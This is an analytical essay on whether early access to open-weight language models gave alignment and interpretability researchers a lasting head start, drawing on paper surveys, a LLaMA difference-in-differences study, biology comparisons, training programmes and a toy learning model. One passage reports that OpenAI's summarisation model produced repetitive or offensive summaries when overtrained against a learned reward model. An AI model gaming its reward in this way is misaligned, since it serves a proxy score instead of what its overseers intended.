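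Authors from universities and other educational organisations contributed to 87% of the open-model papers, and authors from companies to 50%, with many papers written jointly. These figures may exaggerate how much of the benefit of open weights went to people outside industry. Academics are more likely to publish, as Miller and colleagues point out, and the count leaves out private research like Conjecture's.

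### Interpretability research stayed with small models

Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, at Northeastern University and elsewhere, surveyed interpretability research in *NNsight and NDIF* (2024). They started with the 411 works cited in a recent review of the field and removed surveys, papers without experiments on models, papers that studied only closed or custom-built models, and some others. For each of the remaining 184 papers, all published since 2019, they recorded the largest open model studied.

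They then compared the median size of those models with the median size of the open language models released in the same period. The median release was 2.7 times as large as the median model under study in 2019–2020, and 10.3 times as large by 2024. Most interpretability researchers were therefore working with models much smaller than the ones they could download.

The same pattern appears in scores on the MMLU exam, where guessing gets about 25%. Of the papers since February 2023, 60.6% studied only models that scored below 40%. Much better open models came out during this time, so the researchers weren't simply waiting for one. Some of the scores are estimates, because a few older models had no published result and the team gave them the scores of models of similar size.

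Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suspect that hardware and engineering held researchers back. Laboratories with expensive graphics processors can study models with up to 70 billion weights, but larger ones quickly become impractical. Just running a model with 530 billion weights takes about a terabyte of graphics memory, spread over many processors, and researchers then have to make their experimental code work across all of them. The explanation is plausible, and Leahy heard similar complaints from EleutherAI's users. But Fiotto-Kaufman's team was introducing a free service that runs large open models for researchers, so it had a reason to look for a problem the service would solve.

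Less worrying explanations are possible too. A researcher may prefer a small model because experiments run in minutes, or because earlier work on the same model provides a comparison, as it did for the name task. Some of the gap could also come from publishing delays. If the typical open model doubled in size every year, and everyone studied a typical new model but took a year to publish, the survey would find releases twice as large as the models in papers, even though nobody had chosen a small one.

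The survey suggests that a model's release date is a poor guide to when people began practising on it, which is the date that matters for whether early access gave them a head start.

The survey of model sizes also suggests that many newcomers in 2023 and 2024 were learning on fairly weak models, much as people had in 2021. However good or poor that training was, newcomers could still get it, so early users would have a lasting advantage only if their extra years of practice mattered. The survey can't show whether they did.

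### Which conclusions require weights

Researchers can publish a paper about a closed model without learning anything reliable about it. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, March 2026) sets out which conclusions each kind of access can support. It is an argument about method and contains no counts or measurements. One author works at EleutherAI, which has long promoted open models, but readers can check the reasoning themselves.

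| What researchers want to establish | With a closed model | With open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Some system can do a thing at least once | Yes | Yes |
| How well a model performs | Only in principle | Yes |
| How two models compare | Only in principle | Yes |
| Why a model behaves as it does, judging by its outputs | Only in principle | Yes |
| Why it behaves as it does, judging by its internal computations | No | Sometimes, because they may also need the training data or code |

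They see three problems with closed models. The company may change the model without telling anyone. Between March and June 2023, for instance, the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at recognising prime numbers changed by up to 60%, and the GPT-3.5 versions from that comparison are no longer available. Users of a chat product also can't tell how much of an answer came from the language model, because the product may include hidden instructions, filters, web search or a calculator. And the company may withhold information that researchers need, such as the probabilities of words the model didn't choose.

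An example they use illustrates the last problem. A camper forgets her pillow and fills an old sweater with something instead. To test whether a model understands the situation, a researcher can compare the probability it gives to "leaves", which would work, with the probability it gives to "water", which wouldn't. The model's most probable word might be "clothes" whether or not it understands, so its answer alone wouldn't be enough to tell. Asking the model which word is more likely doesn't solve this, because it has no direct access to its own probabilities.

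Michaelov and colleagues don't know of any closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, a model from the same period, that lets users look up the probability of any word they choose. They also give the original GPT-3 as an example of a language model that a company offered on its own, not as part of a larger product. Somebody who practised on GPT-3 in 2020 could therefore see the model's behaviour more directly than most users of closed products can today. This slightly strengthens the case for early access, although a newcomer today can get the same information, and much more, from an open model.

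The points above concern what researchers can validly conclude, but people can also learn from experiments that would never pass peer review. Janus learned a lot about GPT-3 using methods that couldn't produce reliable estimates. Validity still matters for learning, though, because people improve by finding out when they were wrong. If a company quietly updates a model while a user is rewriting a prompt, the user may wrongly credit the new prompt for a better answer. Open weights stay the same until somebody deliberately changes them, so feedback from them is more trustworthy.

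Under this framework, closed models can also be useful for alignment research. A single example of dangerous behaviour can matter even if nobody knows how common it is or what caused it. Early query access could therefore have been good practice for finding new problems such as emergent misalignment, though researchers eventually needed weights to explain them.

### The release of LLaMA

Counting papers doesn't show what researchers would have done without open models. They might have worked just as hard on something else. A natural experiment can help if something outside the researchers' control changes access for some people and not for others. In *Open Sourcing GPTs*, Habibi (2025) tried to use Meta's release of LLaMA on 24 February 2023 as such an experiment. Habibi, an economist, mainly wanted to know why companies give away expensive models. Part of his answer is that a release might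 encourage outsiders to do research that the company can use.

He measured activity on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. GitHub records every contribution a user makes as it happens, including code changes, reviews of other people's changes and problem reports, so its data can show an effect within weeks. Papers and patents appear too long after the work to do that.

His study followed about 6,400 language-model researchers, whom he identified from the code published with their papers. He compared them with about 4,800 people who had contributed to 20 popular projects outside AI, such as a game engine and a database monitor. He didn't use other AI researchers as the comparison group because language models had affected most of them too. He also left out Meta's employees.

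For each person and week, he calculated how far activity was above or below that person's average before the release:

relative change = (contributions that week − earlier weekly average) / earlier weekly average.

Someone who used to make 5 contributions a week and now makes 10 scores 1, meaning an increase of 100%. The estimated effect of the release is then

(average change among language-model researchers) − (average change in the comparison group).

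This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a public holiday. It gives the effect of LLaMA only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without it.

Habibi estimated that the release raised the researchers' activity by about 120%. The rise was larger among academics (135%) than among people in industry (89%). He then repeated the analysis in several ways.

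| Version of the analysis | Estimated increase |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 120% |
| Allowing each group its own steady trend | 134% |
| Weighting the comparison group to match the researchers' earlier activity | 111% |
| Including only people whose papers use the phrase "language model" | 140% |
| Identifying researchers by grouping papers with similar text | 124% |
| Counting only changes to public code | 37% |
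| Using daily data and stopping before GPT-4 | 34%, or 62% allowing for trends |

The estimates all point in the same direction, which makes a simple coding error or an unlucky choice of group less likely, but they vary widely in size. The increase in public code came from academics, with no clear change among people in industry.

The percentages also give a lot of weight to people who had done very little before. Suppose one researcher goes from 10 contributions a week to 11, a 10% increase, and another goes from 0.5 to 3, a 500% increase. Their average increase is 255%, although their combined total rises by only a third.

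Habibi checked this by analysing the raw counts, and found an increase of 0.78 contributions per person a week. He also used Poisson regression, a standard method for counts, which gave a figure of 1.133. His table doesn't make clear whether this is a ratio, which would mean that activity rose by about 13%, or a coefficient, which would mean that it roughly tripled. If it is a ratio, the overall increase was much smaller than 120%.

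### ChatGPT and GPT-4

Timing is the most serious problem with the study. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three months before LLaMA came out, and GPT-4 18 days after. Both made language models more attractive to study, and presumably mattered much more to language-model researchers than to people working on a game engine, so the comparison group can't remove their effects. If ChatGPT led researchers to start projects in January and they were writing most of the code in April, the method would attribute the increase to LLaMA.

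Habibi addressed the GPT-4 problem with a daily analysis that ends before GPT-4's release and still finds an increase of 34% or 62%. Activity also didn't jump when GPT-4 came out. This is decent evidence that GPT-4 didn't cause the first part of the rise. However, he left out the week after LLaMA's release, so the estimate rests on only about ten days of later activity. We can't tell from those days how much of the rise over the next two months was due to LLaMA.

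He explains the smaller short-term estimate by saying that LLaMA's effect took time to build up. This is likely, since people need time to download a model and plan a project. But the effects of GPT-4 and ChatGPT could also have built up slowly, without a visible jump on the day of release. Ending the analysis before GPT-4's release also doesn't rule out an effect from ChatGPT, which was available for the whole period he studied.

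The two groups' activity was already developing differently before LLaMA's release. Allowing for steady trends didn't reduce the estimate, which is reassuring, but interest in language models wasn't growing steadily in early 2023. Conference deadlines could also have affected activity. A major one fell on 17 May, towards the end of the study, but Habibi thinks it made little difference because activity was about as high the following week.

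Habibi's choice of researchers may also be a problem. He collected his list of papers in January 2024 and doesn't describe excluding those that came out after LLaMA. If he kept them, someone could count as a language-model researcher because of a project they coded in April 2023. That person would very likely be busier after the release than before it, whatever Meta had done. Restricting the group to people who had published on language models before February 2023 would fix this, but his alternative ways of identifying researchers wouldn't, because they used the same collection of papers.

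Habibi says strong causal claims aren't justified, partly because he couldn't see who had used LLaMA. He argues only that a release can encourage research, and that the consistency of his results suggests this one did. That seems fair. I would be surprised if such a widely used model had no effect, but we can't tell from the study whether the effect was closer to 10% or 100%.

Even a perfect estimate would be limited evidence about expertise. Most people in the study were established enough to have code attached to a paper, and the release came at the very end of the period in question. Habibi didn't separate alignment or interpretability from other research on language models. More contributions also don't mean more skill, because a beginner may need twenty attempts at something an expert gets right in two.

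In the week after LLaMA's release, the researchers' activity on GitHub fell sharply. Habibi suggests that they were exploring the new model instead of working on their existing projects. If he is right, the week when people may have been learning most about LLaMA appears in the data as a drop in research.

A better natural experiment would compare people who wanted the same model but got it at different times. LLaMA is poorly suited to this because Meta's application process stopped mattering once somebody leaked the weights. GPT-3 is more promising because OpenAI required approval for well over a year. Researchers with OpenAI's records could compare people who applied in the same week but waited for different lengths of time. They would have to allow for people who got in because they knew someone at OpenAI and others who borrowed an account, but they could at least follow the earlier and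 later groups and test what each had learned.

### Cell cultures and engineered mice

Biology offers cleaner natural experiments, because biologists share thousands of materials, and access to some has changed while access to others has stayed the same. Jeffrey Furman and Scott Stern studied culture collections in *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants* (2011). These collections store cells and microorganisms, verify their identity, and send samples to other laboratories.

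Papers about materials in a major collection might attract more citations simply because collections acquire the most important materials. Furman and Stern therefore studied materials that moved into a major collection for reasons unrelated to their scientific promise, such as a change in the funding or employment of the people who had kept them. They compared citations to the associated papers before and after the move, using similar papers as a comparison group. Citations rose substantially after the move, so access and reliable quality control seem to have increased later research.

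In *Of Mice and Academics* (2016), Fiona Murray and colleagues studied how easier access to genetically engineered mice affected research. DuPont held rights over two important technologies for engineering mice and restricted researchers who used them. In the late 1990s, the United States National Institutes of Health reached agreements with DuPont that made access much easier for academics. The team compared later research using these mice with research using other kinds of mice that the agreements didn't cover. Easier access brought in new researchers and led to more varied projects, without reducing the creation of new engineered mice.

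These designs are much stronger than a comparison of the periods before and after LLaMA's release. The agreements covered some mice and not others, so a general rise in interest in mouse genetics would have affected both groups. When OpenAI released GPT-2, there was no similar set of withheld models that outsiders were trying to study at the same time. OpenAI and Meta also chose when to release their models, and may have released them when interest was already growing.

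The comparison with language models is imperfect in other ways. A culture collection is valuable partly because it certifies what a sample contains, whereas anyone who downloads a model gets an exact copy. Laboratories have to keep mice alive and breed them. Copying a model costs almost nothing, though running it may require expensive hardware. Losing access to one model might also matter less than losing access to one strain of mouse, because a researcher without GPT-3 could sometimes use GPT-J instead, while a biologist may have no good substitute for the strain.

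The arrival of new researchers is the finding closest to the claim about early access, since open models also seem to have drawn people into a field. But Murray and colleagues identified these researchers by their publications. Someone who published for the first time on one of DuPont's mice might have been a student learning the techniques, or might have worked with other mice for twenty years and only needed permission to use DuPont's.

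## Would the expertise have arisen anyway?

Murray's team could compare DuPont's mice with mice that the agreements didn't cover. The closest thing to a comparison group for language models is people who learned to study neural networks without GPT-J, the GPT-3 query service or EleutherAI's server. Academics began studying BERT's internals in 2018. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic worked on models their companies had trained, and hundreds of people have entered the field through short training programmes since 2021. Their histories suggest that most of the skills would have arisen without the early open GPT-style models, but probably later, and in fewer people who cared about alignment.

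### Academics and BERT

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle language, were already publishing on how neural networks work internally in 2016, as Saphra and Wiegreffe recount in *Mechanistic?* (2024). They began with recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one word at a time. Interest grew when transformers such as BERT took over the field's standard tasks. A workshop called BlackboxNLP started in 2018 and quickly became one of the most popular at NLP conferences, and in 2020 the field's main association gave interpretability its own conference track. The count of about ten interpretability papers among 1,449 submissions for 2019 came from a general machine-learning conference, so it probably missed much of this work.

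Someone who had learned on GPT-2 would recognize many of the academics' methods. Leahy's group trained classifiers on a GPT model's activations one layer at a time, as academics had done with such probes on other networks since 2016. In 2019 several groups found attention heads in BERT that tracked grammatical relations. Others linked single neurons to sentiment, grammar or bias, and often checked the link by changing the neuron and seeing how the output changed.

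The academics also made instructive mistakes. Some of their probes seemed to extract more information from random numbers than from a trained network, which meant the probes were learning the task themselves. By 2019 researchers were proposing better baselines and simpler probes. People working on sparse autoencoders learned a similar lesson about the need for strong comparisons about five years later, in 2024 or 2025.

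This route also relied on an open model, since Google had released BERT's weights. So BERT research is good evidence that interpretability skill didn't depend on GPT-2 in particular, but it does little to show that the skill would have arisen without open weights. If no company had released a language model before 2023, most of the BERT work wouldn't have happened either, and academics would have been left with recurrent networks small enough to train themselves. Nor could anyone have used BERT to learn what janus learned from GPT-3, because BERT fills in missing words instead of continuing a text.

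### From image models to Anthropic

The phrase "mechanistic interpretability" comes from research on images. Chris Olah coined it for a series of posts that he and others at OpenAI published between March 2020 and April 2021. The posts explained what the neurons of an image classifier do in terms of the weights connecting them. Olah mainly studied InceptionV1, a public classifier from Google. Most people who interpreted image models at the time made saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that affect a decision most. Doubts about those maps were growing, and Olah wanted a name for a different kind of work.

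Several of these researchers moved to Anthropic and began studying language models in 2021, using transformers that Anthropic had trained. They described induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated pattern. Given "ABABA", the heads find the "B" that followed an earlier "A" and raise the score of "B" as the next letter. Academics had already catalogued what individual attention heads do, but Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the Anthropic work with going further by explaining how pairs of heads work together.

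The best evidence that the field's central ideas didn't need an open language model is that the people involved had something better, colleagues who had built the strongest model of its time. Eight people credited on OpenAI's GPT-3 paper are also credited on a 2022 Anthropic paper on making neurons easier to interpret. The author lists are long, so some of the eight may have done little of the interpretability work, but they were still colleagues of the people who did. Sparse autoencoders also seem not to have depended on an open model, since Anthropic and the Pythia group published work on them within a month of each other.

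But a laboratory trains only the people it hires. Neel Nanda taught outsiders what he had learned at Anthropic, and he needed open models to do it.

### Human feedback inside OpenAI

Open access at first contributed even less to the skills of training models on human judgements. In 2020 OpenAI published work on summarising Reddit posts. According to Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, the retrained model wrote better summaries than the posts' own writers had.

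To get there, the researchers had to deal with the sort of practical problems with human judges that Cotra later listed. They also found that the model wrote repetitive or offensive summaries if they trained it too hard to score well with a second model, which had learned to imitate the judges, so they penalised it for straying too far from the human examples. So in the same year that janus first tried GPT-3 in a text adventure, OpenAI's staff were learning first-hand how this kind of training goes wrong. Outsiders couldn't retrain GPT-3 until December 2021.

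| Route | Models | Did it need an open language model? | Who could take it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic NLP, from 2016 | Recurrent networks, then BERT | Yes, for BERT | Students and academics |
| Circuits in image models, 2020–21 | InceptionV1 | No, but the image model was open | Mainly OpenAI staff |
| Transformer circuits, from 2021 | Anthropic's own | No | Anthropic staff |
| Human feedback, 2020 | OpenAI's own | No | OpenAI staff |

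### Two groups that hardly talked

Even if academics already had many of these skills, alignment researchers mostly didn't learn from them. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, people often took up mechanistic interpretability of language models because they thought AI might threaten human survival, and many came from outside NLP or even outside machine learning. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their work on forums such as LessWrong, on Discord and Slack, or at invitation-only workshops. Some alignment researchers opposed academic publication because they feared it would help others build more powerful models. Many academics didn't know this community existed.

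When the mechanistic interpretability community began to publish at conferences, academics complained that it was presenting old ideas as new. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote in 2023 that one paper ignored a large body of work from the previous five years. Another academic joked that it was the time of year for reinventing probing again. There was some truth in these complaints. Two academic groups had applied activation patching to neural networks in 2020, but in his popular guide to the field, Nanda credited the technique to a 2022 paper. He counted patching as mechanistic, but not the 2022 paper, which had used it to edit facts in a model.

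Saphra and Wiegreffe had both published in the older tradition, so they may be inclined to see continuity where the newcomers saw something new. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) records the newcomers' view that their detailed explanations gave deeper insight into what models do. The distinction has mostly disappeared since then. In the comments on *What did scheming, mech interp mean pre-2023?*, a commenter cites the posters at a 2026 mechanistic interpretability workshop as proof that the label now covers even linear probes.

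The episode is evidence both for and against the importance of the head start. People who had models to work on rediscovered probing and other tools without much help, so these skills don't seem to depend on any one group having had access first. But alignment researchers didn't acquire academic expertise just because it existed, just as Collins's physicists couldn't build a working laser from a published circuit diagram alone. Without GPT-2 or GPT-J, some people worried about AI would have done doctorates with NLP groups. Others would probably have stuck to theory or waited for a job at a laboratory.

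### Better access without open weights

Companies could also have given outsiders more access without releasing weights. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, reviewed papers and interviewed researchers to find out what this would take. They distinguished five kinds of access: generating text from a model, retraining it, inspecting its internals, changing its internals, and having background information such as its training data. Generating text was enough for much of the work on measuring what models can do, though some retraining first was preferable. Interpretability research often required both inspecting and changing a model's internals. Researchers reported dropping some projects because they couldn't get suitable access.

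Their main recommendation was a special query service for trusted researchers. It would show the scores of possible tokens, keep old model versions available, allow retraining and offer related models of several sizes. Its core features didn't include a way to read or change activations. So even if companies had built the service in 2020, researchers would have learned a lot from it about evaluating and retraining models but little about interpretability.

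A later essay, *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, argues that open weights help safety research outside the companies, but would help much less if companies gave safety researchers better access. A commenter doubted that releasing the largest models mattered much, because safety researchers seemed to make little use of the weights of DeepSeek's biggest models and mostly used open models with 8 or 32 billion parameters. The essay's writer replied that people did use one with 70 billion. If small models are enough, a university or charity could have trained some for researchers to share, as EleutherAI more or less did with Pythia. That makes it easier to imagine the skills arising without any company's release.

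### Five weeks in London

The most direct evidence on how long the skills take to learn comes from people who started late. ARENA, a London programme that teaches technical skills for AI safety, ran its eighth course from 25 May to 26 June 2026. The course had 571 applications, and 26 people finished it.

The course still relies heavily on the early open models. Participants build GPT-2 from scratch, and in the interpretability week they use TransformerLens and study induction heads, sparse autoencoders and the circuit for the name task. ARENA's course material shows how to reproduce the GPT-2 paper on that circuit and suggests improving path patching as a final project. Arthur Conmy, who worked on the original circuit, gave a guest talk during the interpretability week.

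One participant said the day spent building GPT-2 felt like learning "months of work in just a few hours". Leahy spent about 200 hours on his copy in 2019, but he was training a full-sized model, which is a much bigger job than writing the code for the network. Even so, a student today can skip a good deal of what he had to work out.

ARENA participants rated their interpretability skill at 3.7 out of 10 before the course and 6.4 after it. Their rating for finding circuits rose from 4.3 to 7.9. They estimated that learning all the material alone would have taken 9.6 weeks. ARENA compares this with the programme's full five weeks, but the last week was for projects. The estimate covers only the four taught weeks, so by the participants' own reckoning they learned more than twice as fast on the course.

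These are self-assessments from a survey by an organisation that wanted to show its value, and nobody tested the participants. Several also said that they or others got through only about half of the interpretability material. Twelve participants had doctorates or were working on them, and eight had some experience of AI safety, so they were not ordinary beginners. One thought they could have learned the material alone almost as quickly, but said the course gave them the structure and motivation to do it.

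At the end of the course, six of the 26 participants had full-time AI safety jobs lined up, but all six had received their offers before it began. Six more were applying for jobs, two of them as a result of attending. Earlier participants have gone on to further training at MATS, or to Apollo Research, METR and the UK's AI Security Institute. The material also works outside London. According to *Widening AI safety's talent pipeline*, 19 of 21 people finished a version taught on Saturdays over 14 weeks in Sydney and Melbourne in 2025.

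### From training to publication

MATS is a fellowship that gives newcomers an experienced researcher as a mentor and money for computing, so the models they use depend on the project. Its autumn 2026 programme lasts ten weeks and accepts technical researchers with no background in machine learning. By MATS's own count, 446 people took part over four years and co-wrote more than 150 papers.

The clearest evidence of how soon fellows publish is MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, an unsigned analysis of its intakes. About six months after the programme, 12 of the 87 fellows in one intake had a publication. After about two years, 26 of 42 fellows in another intake had one, as did 31 of 33 in the intake that followed it. So a typical fellow publishes between six months and two years after finishing. Some fellows had published before they arrived, and a strong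 earlier record was the best single predictor of later papers in the two most recent intakes studied.

MATS says that 80% of the people who finished its programme before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security. An earlier survey shows how uncertain such figures can be. In 2024, 72 people responded, 46% of those who had been through the first four MATS programmes. Of these, 78% were doing alignment research, though more than a third of that group were working independently. If none of the people who didn't respond were doing alignment research, the true share was about 36%, and if all of them were, it was about 90%. Two-thirds of the respondents had published alignment research, but the most common form was a post on LessWrong.

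The 2024 respondents valued other people most. Fellow participants were a large part of the benefit for 82% of them, and mentors for 72%. One wrote that the most valuable thing had been quickly absorbing how experienced researchers see the world, which is roughly what Collins would have predicted. In a 2025 survey, people most often said MATS had helped them by improving their skills (32 mentions). They also mentioned a stronger CV (30), contacts (24) and a mentor's reference (21). So former fellows' success in finding jobs is only partial evidence that they learned something.

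EleutherAI's own programme shows that newcomers can produce research with far fewer resources. In August 2025 it ran a five-week online programme for people with little research experience, with no budget according to its May 2026 retrospective. More than 500 people applied, EleutherAI accepted 142, and 99 were still active at the end. The projects led to at least four workshop papers, which were the first publications for most of the participants involved. One participant, a physicist, went on to MATS and thought the programme had been decisive in his application.

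Only one of the four papers is close to alignment or interpretability. To reduce false statements, it uses directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits, a method other researchers had introduced that year. The others are about continuing piano music, compressing audio and spatial reasoning from images. Still, a beginner who can build on a method within months of its invention hasn't lost much by missing GPT-J.

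The programmes suggest that people need access to models, and usually to experienced colleagues, but that they can start years late and still be publishing within a year or two. The programmes can't show whether these people are as good as those who began in 2020, because the standard for a workshop paper is fairly low.

### What are 30 extra months worth?

A toy model helps to see how much depends on the speed of learning. It is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose that a person's skill after t months of practice, as a share of the highest level anyone could reach, is

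S(t) = 1 − e^(−t/τ).

The constant τ (tau) is the number of months it takes to get 63% of the way. Progress is fast at first and then slows, as with most things people learn.

One person starts in July 2020, when EleutherAI formed, and another in January 2023. By January 2024 they have 42 and 12 months of practice. If τ is 6 months, they have reached 99.9% and 86% of maximum skill, and an employer would hardly notice the difference for most jobs. If τ is 36 months, they have reached 69% and 28%.

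In both cases the newcomer reaches any given level exactly 30 months after the early starter, but the gap between their levels on a particular date differs. That gap also shrinks if both keep going. With τ at 36, they would be at about 88% and 71% by October 2026.

Skills go out of date as well. Suppose that old skill fades at a steady rate, so that somebody who stopped practising would keep only e^(−t/σ) of it after t months. The formula becomes

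S(t) = σ/(σ + τ) · (1 − e^(−t(1/τ + 1/σ))).

With σ at 12 months, a person who stops loses nearly two-thirds of their skill in a year.

| τ, in months | Does old skill fade? | After 42 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | No | 99.9% | 86% |
| 36 | No | 69% | 28% |
| 6 | Yes, σ = 12 | 67% | 63% |
| 36 | Yes, σ = 12 | 25% | 18% |

Fading hurts the early starter far more because they have more skill to lose. With τ at 36, their lead falls from about 40 percentage points to less than 7. So when skills become obsolete quickly, an early start soon stops mattering, much as it does when people learn quickly, but everyone ends up less skilled.

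This rate of fading seems right for knowledge of GPT-3's quirks but much too high for the habit of checking an explanation against a simple baseline. ARENA has to keep rewriting its course because techniques in AI safety can become obsolete within months, but it still teaches a circuit that researchers found in 2022. When MATS scored applicants for summer 2026, it multiplied their rating for research skill by 0.85 if their experience was in a neighbouring area and by 0.6 if it was in a distant one. The people choosing applicants guessed these multipliers rather than deriving them from a measurement of how well skills transfer. Multiplying the 69% and 28% by 0.6 would leave 41% and 17%.

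### How to find τ

The natural way to estimate τ would be to test people at several points in their training on problems they hadn't seen. If learners typically reached half of the top level after h months, τ would be h divided by ln 2, or about 1.44h. The hard part would be marking the answers, because experts would have to judge, without knowing who wrote each one, whether an explanation of a model's behaviour was correct and whether the experiments supported it.

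Existing figures don't give a credible estimate of τ. On ARENA's scale, 1 meant a complete beginner and 10 a complete expert, so a rise from 3.7 to 6.4 takes someone from 30% of the way up to 60%. If that took five weeks, τ is about nine weeks, and a person who carried on at the same rate would be within half a percent of complete expertise after a year, which is implausible. The participants were presumably rating how well they knew the course material, which people do learn quickly. Publication rates are no better, because they combine the time it takes to learn with the time it takes to write a paper and get it accepted.

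The value of τ probably differs by skill. It may be a few weeks for using TransformerLens, but it could be several years for knowing which experiment is worth running. Any advantage the early starters have would be in the latter, so a test that covered only the tools would miss it.

Early starters also made learning faster for the people who came after them, which strengthens the case for early access. ARENA can teach the name task in a day or so because five people spent months on it in 2022. To calculate what would have happened without early access, we need τ for newcomers who had no such help, and we can't get that from ARENA.

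The difference could be large. Suppose τ is 36 months for people who learn alone and 6 months for people with good teaching. A pioneer would be at 69% after 42 months, and a well-taught newcomer would be at 86% after 12. If the pioneers had never started, the newcomer would have had to learn alone and would be at 28% after the same 12 months. Comparing only the pioneer with the well-taught newcomer leaves out this benefit and makes the early start look worthless.

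That is the most favourable case for early access, and it is probably too favourable. Without early access, people could still have learned from BERT researchers and Anthropic, and academics were teaching students to probe networks before GPT-3. Still, the speed of late entrants is weaker evidence than it first looks that early access didn't matter.

### When time is short

In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Cotra wrote that she expected most of the know-how from such work would "eventually be developed anyway", and this history bears that out. But she argued that speeding it up and improving its quality could still be quite valuable, especially if there is little time before very powerful AI, because then the know-how wouldn't have time to develop on its own.

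Her concession is most convincing for the skills she had in mind, because any company that wants to sell an assistant has to learn how to collect human judgements and train on them. Companies have less commercial reason to find out why a model gives a particular answer, so outsiders have more influence over how soon that happens. But academics were doing this work with BERT for their own reasons, and Anthropic assigned staff to it soon after the company was founded.

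The quality of research depends partly on the conditions people work in. She thought that if companies did only the minimum needed to sell products, researchers would meet serious problems while rushing to handle emergencies and watching their competitors. Equally skilled people would probably do worse work then than if they had met the same problems earlier, in weaker models.

In the toy model, whether an early start matters depends on when the expertise is needed. With τ at 36 months and no fading, a person who started in July 2020 reaches 90% in the middle of 2027, while one who started in January 2023 takes until the end of 2029. If alignment researchers most need people at that level in 2028, only the person who started in 2020 will have reached it. If they need them in January 2035, the two will be at 99% and 98%, and early access to GPT-3 will hardly matter.
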